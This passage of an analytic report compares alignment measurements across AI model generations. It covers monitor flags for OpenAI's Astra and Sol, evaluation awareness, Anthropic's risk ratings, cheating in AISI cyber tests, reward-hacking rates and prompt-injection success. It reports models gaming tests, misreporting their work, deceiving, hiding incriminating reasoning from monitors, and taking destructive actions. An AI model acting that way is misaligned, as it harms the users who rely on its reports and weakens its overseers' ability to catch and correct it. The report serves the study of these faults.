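OpenAI dropped two tests of resistance to hidden instructions because recent models nearly always passed them. It expanned its monitor from six kinds of misbehaviour to 11, and it revised some of its alignment tests less than three weeks after releasing Astra. These changes are sensible, since a test that every model passes can't distinguish between them, but they leave many comparisons with only two models, too few to show a trend. It can also be hard for outsiders to tell what a score measured. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, researchers at Stanford, told Fortune (2026) that the Astra card does not always properly explain how OpenAI ran its tests.

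The way developers choose questions can also make a new model look better than it is. OpenAI builds some tests from conversations in which its earlier models did badly. Suppose an old and a new model each get 5% of questions wrong but share only half of their mistakes. If OpenAI builds a test from 1,000 questions the old model got wrong, the new model gets 500 of them right and seems to make half as many mistakes, although its overall error rate is the same. The replayed coding tasks avoid this problem because OpenAI did not select them for Sol's failures.

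Some of the fall from 73 flags for Sol to 34 for Astra could come from misbehaviour that has become harder to see. OpenAI's monitor identified misbehaviour by reading the model's written reasoning, and the company reports that Astra is less likely than Sol to include incriminating information there. If the monitor caught 90% of Sol's serious misbehaviour but only 42% of Astra's, the two models would have behaved equally badly. A gap that large seems unlikely, because OpenAI's tests suggest that many highly destructive actions would be obvious without the reasoning.

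Evaluation awareness raises a similar doubt. Astra's reasoning showed signs of it in 9.6% of the replayed tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol. When OpenAI excluded tasks in which either model showed such signs, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol, which is reassuring to the extent that the signs are reliable. In Apollo Research's tests, Astra showed awareness in 41.1% of samples at a high reasoning setting, and Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment either way.

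### Fewer faults per task, more faults in total

The number of harmful actions can also rise from one model to the next even as the rate falls. Suppose a model does something harmful in 1 of every 10,000 tasks, and customers give it a million tasks a day. That makes 100 harmful actions a day. Its successor does something harmful in only 1 of every 50,000 tasks, but customers like it and give it ten million tasks a day. The rate has fallen by 80%, but the number of harmful actions has doubled to 200 a day.

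Astra has a lower rate of serious flags than Sol, but it would also produce as many in total if people used it about 2.1 times as much as they had used Sol. At Astra's rate, a million tasks like those of OpenAI's staff would produce about 630 serious flags. OpenAI warns that work inside the company differs from customers' work, so this is not an estimate for public use.

Customers have reason to care mostly about the rate, because it measures how likely their own next task is to go wrong. The total matters more to outsiders such as Hugging Face, who can be harmed by any agent's misbehaviour, whoever is using it. A company's customers could therefore become more satisfied while its agents did more damage to everyone else.

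### Anthropic's risk ratings

Since 2025 Anthropic has published overall assessments of the risk that its models' own misaligned actions will contribute to a catastrophe. The first was a pilot report on Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic asked METR to review (Anthropic, 2025). In the report, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) judged the risk "very low, but not fully negligible". Holden Karnofsky, a co-author, had argued three years earlier that AI safety is hard to measure.

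The wording hardly changed for Opus 4.6, whose risk Anthropic called "very low but not negligible". With Claude Mythos Preview, in spring 2026, the company kept "very low" but said the risk was higher than for earlier models. It repeated this judgement for Opus 4.8 and, in July, for Opus 5, according to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.8* and *Claude Opus 5*). The executive summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 gives two reasons: Opus 5 was not more capable overall than Fable 5, whose risk the company had already rated "very low", and it had no new worrying tendencies. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Sonnet 5, a model in its cheaper line, also describes the risk as very low, though higher than for previous Sonnet models. Anthropic rated the risk of Opus 5.5, released in September, as "low".

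These ratings got worse while some of the measured behaviour got better. *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card* reports that Mythos Preview attempted something destructive in only 0.3% of cases in one of Anthropic's tests, and was less destructive than Opus 4.6 in another. The analysis suggests that both can be true because a more powerful model, which people trust with more, does greater damage when it fails.

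A rating is a judgement by the company that sells the model, so it is weaker evidence than a repeated test. But a company has little commercial reason to describe its newest product as riskier than its last, so these rising risk ratings are more believable than falling ones would be. We cannot tell from the ratings whether misaligned actions became more common, more serious or harder to rule out.

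### Faults that did not keep falling

AISI measured how often five models cheated in its cybersecurity tests by taking shortcuts or breaking the rules. The Decoder reports rates of 14.1% for GPT-5.4, 11.4% for GPT-5.5 and 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-5.4's figure comes from 475 runs. If the other models had about as many, chance alone could easily produce differences this small. Three successive OpenAI models therefore showed no clear progress. Two Anthropic models cheated somewhat less, at 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 7.8% for Mythos Preview.

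Models' honesty about their finished work has gone up and down. In OpenAI's tests, Astra misreported its coding work about a quarter as often as Sol, for example by claiming to have checked something it had not. When OpenAI took away a search tool that a task needed, Astra failed to mention the problem about a tenth as often as Sol. GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI shelved, showed more deception in internal tests than its predecessors, according to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*. GPT-6.2 Astra, which followed in November, performed much like GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes that finding from OpenAI's system card, and another that the new model showed more signs of evaluation awareness.

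An improvement in one version can evidently be lost in the next, even within the same family of models and only a few weeks later.

### Have the faults customers notice fallen faster?

If customers drive most of the correction, the faults they notice should decline faster than the ones they don't. Factual errors are the clearest example of a fault they notice. OpenAI tests new models on conversations in which users have reported a factual error. Astra made substantially fewer errors than Sol in these conversations and was much less likely to repeat the one the user had reported. This use of customers' complaints is what the optimists would expect, although a test built from old models' errors somewhat favours any new model.

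Sycophancy is harder to track across models. OpenAI called GPT-5, which it released after the GPT-4o rollback, less sycophantic, but one company's statement about one release cannot establish a trend. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* shows no upward trend, though this does not mean that sycophancy has fallen.

Some faults that customers would seldom notice fell much further than factual errors probably did, and others rose. Between Sol and Astra, falsified data labels became about 200 times rarer, while completed supply-chain attacks became more than four times as common. Unauthorised payments, which customers notice very quickly, fell from 7.4% to 4.3% of the relevant office tasks when the models had the approval policy. This was a smaller proportional fall than in most of OpenAI's tests of hidden faults.

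These figures are not enough to establish whether visible faults fall faster than hidden ones. OpenAI chose most of the tests, the tests differ in difficulty, and hidden faults that nobody has a test for do not appear. A fair comparison would need outsiders to run a fixed set of secret tests for both kinds of fault on every new model for several years.

These results count against one simple form of the sceptics' argument, that hidden faults never improve, because several improved a great deal after OpenAI began testing for them. But customer complaints cannot explain improvements in behaviour that customers never saw. Dedicated safety work measured that behaviour, and the Hugging Face attack gave the company a reason to act on the measurements. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI says it now requires stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training, and admits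 that this slows its releases.

In December the AI safety company Gray Swan began publishing its own tests of leading models. It found reward hacking in 0.8% of cases for GPT-6.2 Astra, 4.1% for Claude Opus 5.5, 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*. All four companies compete for customers, so competition alone evidently does not bring reward hacking down to a common low level. But Gemini 3.8 Flash is not Google's most advanced model, and a single round of tests cannot show whether any company is improving.

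Zico Kolter, one of Gray Swan's founders, hopes that publishing the results will start a "race to the top". Customers could then choose a model partly by faults they would never have noticed themselves, though they would need to compare results from more than one test. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports that attackers using hidden malicious instructions succeeded only 2.3% of the time against another Google model, Gemini 4 Argon, the best result of any model tested.
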